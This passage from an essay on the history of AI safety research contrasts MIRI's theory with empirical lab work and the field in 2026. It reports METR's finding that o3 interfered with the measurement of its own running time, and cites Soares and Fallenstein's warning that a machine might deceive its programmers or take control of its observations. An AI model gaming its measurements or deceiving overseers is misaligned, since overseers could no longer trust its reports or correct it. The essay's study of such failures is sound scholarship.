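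MIRI announced its turn towards machine learning in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems" appeared, and Soares attributed the change to new staff with their own views, so it was probably not a reaction to the paper. The laboratories' experiments resemble what Goertzel had recommended, but machine learning researchers already tested their systems as a matter of course and did not need him to suggest it.

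Open Philanthropy suspected that MIRI had also done some harm. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. It is impossible to say how much this slowed research, because nobody knows how many researchers would otherwise have taken up the problem.

Deep learning probably changed both agendas more than either side changed the other's. It gave the experimenters systems that were general enough to be interesting and weak enough to study. It also gave the theorists a likely design for AGI, which Legg had said they needed, but nobody could read such a system's reasoning from its code. The ideal agents of 2014 had explicit goals and beliefs, whereas a neural network's goals, if it has any, are encoded in billions of numbers, and finding them is largely an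 experimental problem.

### Theory and experiment in 2026

By 2026, most of the prominent technical work on AI safety was empirical. Researchers at AI companies and at organisations such as METR trained models, tested them for deception and cheating, and tried to interpret their internal workings. No reliable count of theoretical and empirical researchers seems to exist, and any count would depend on how one classified people who do both.

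Theory also continued outside MIRI's old programme, as in the work of Demski, Bengio and the proponents of guaranteed safe AI. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on theory and housed the evaluation team that became METR, so an organisation could evidently do both kinds of work without settling which should come first.

Theoretical and experimental work now overlap in several places. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that an agent rewarded for what it observes may take control of its observations instead of improving the world. METR later found a simple version of this failure when o3 interfered with the measurement of its own running time, and showed when and how often it occurred.

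Many researchers also hope to have AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a path on which people control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their labour. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein allowed for some of this, but made an exception for problems such as corrigibility. They argued that nobody could safely give such a problem to a highly intelligent machine with incentives to deceive its programmers, because the machine might return an answer that served its own ends. Carlsmith's path therefore requires people to solve enough of the problem themselves, by theory or experiment, to know which answers they can trust.
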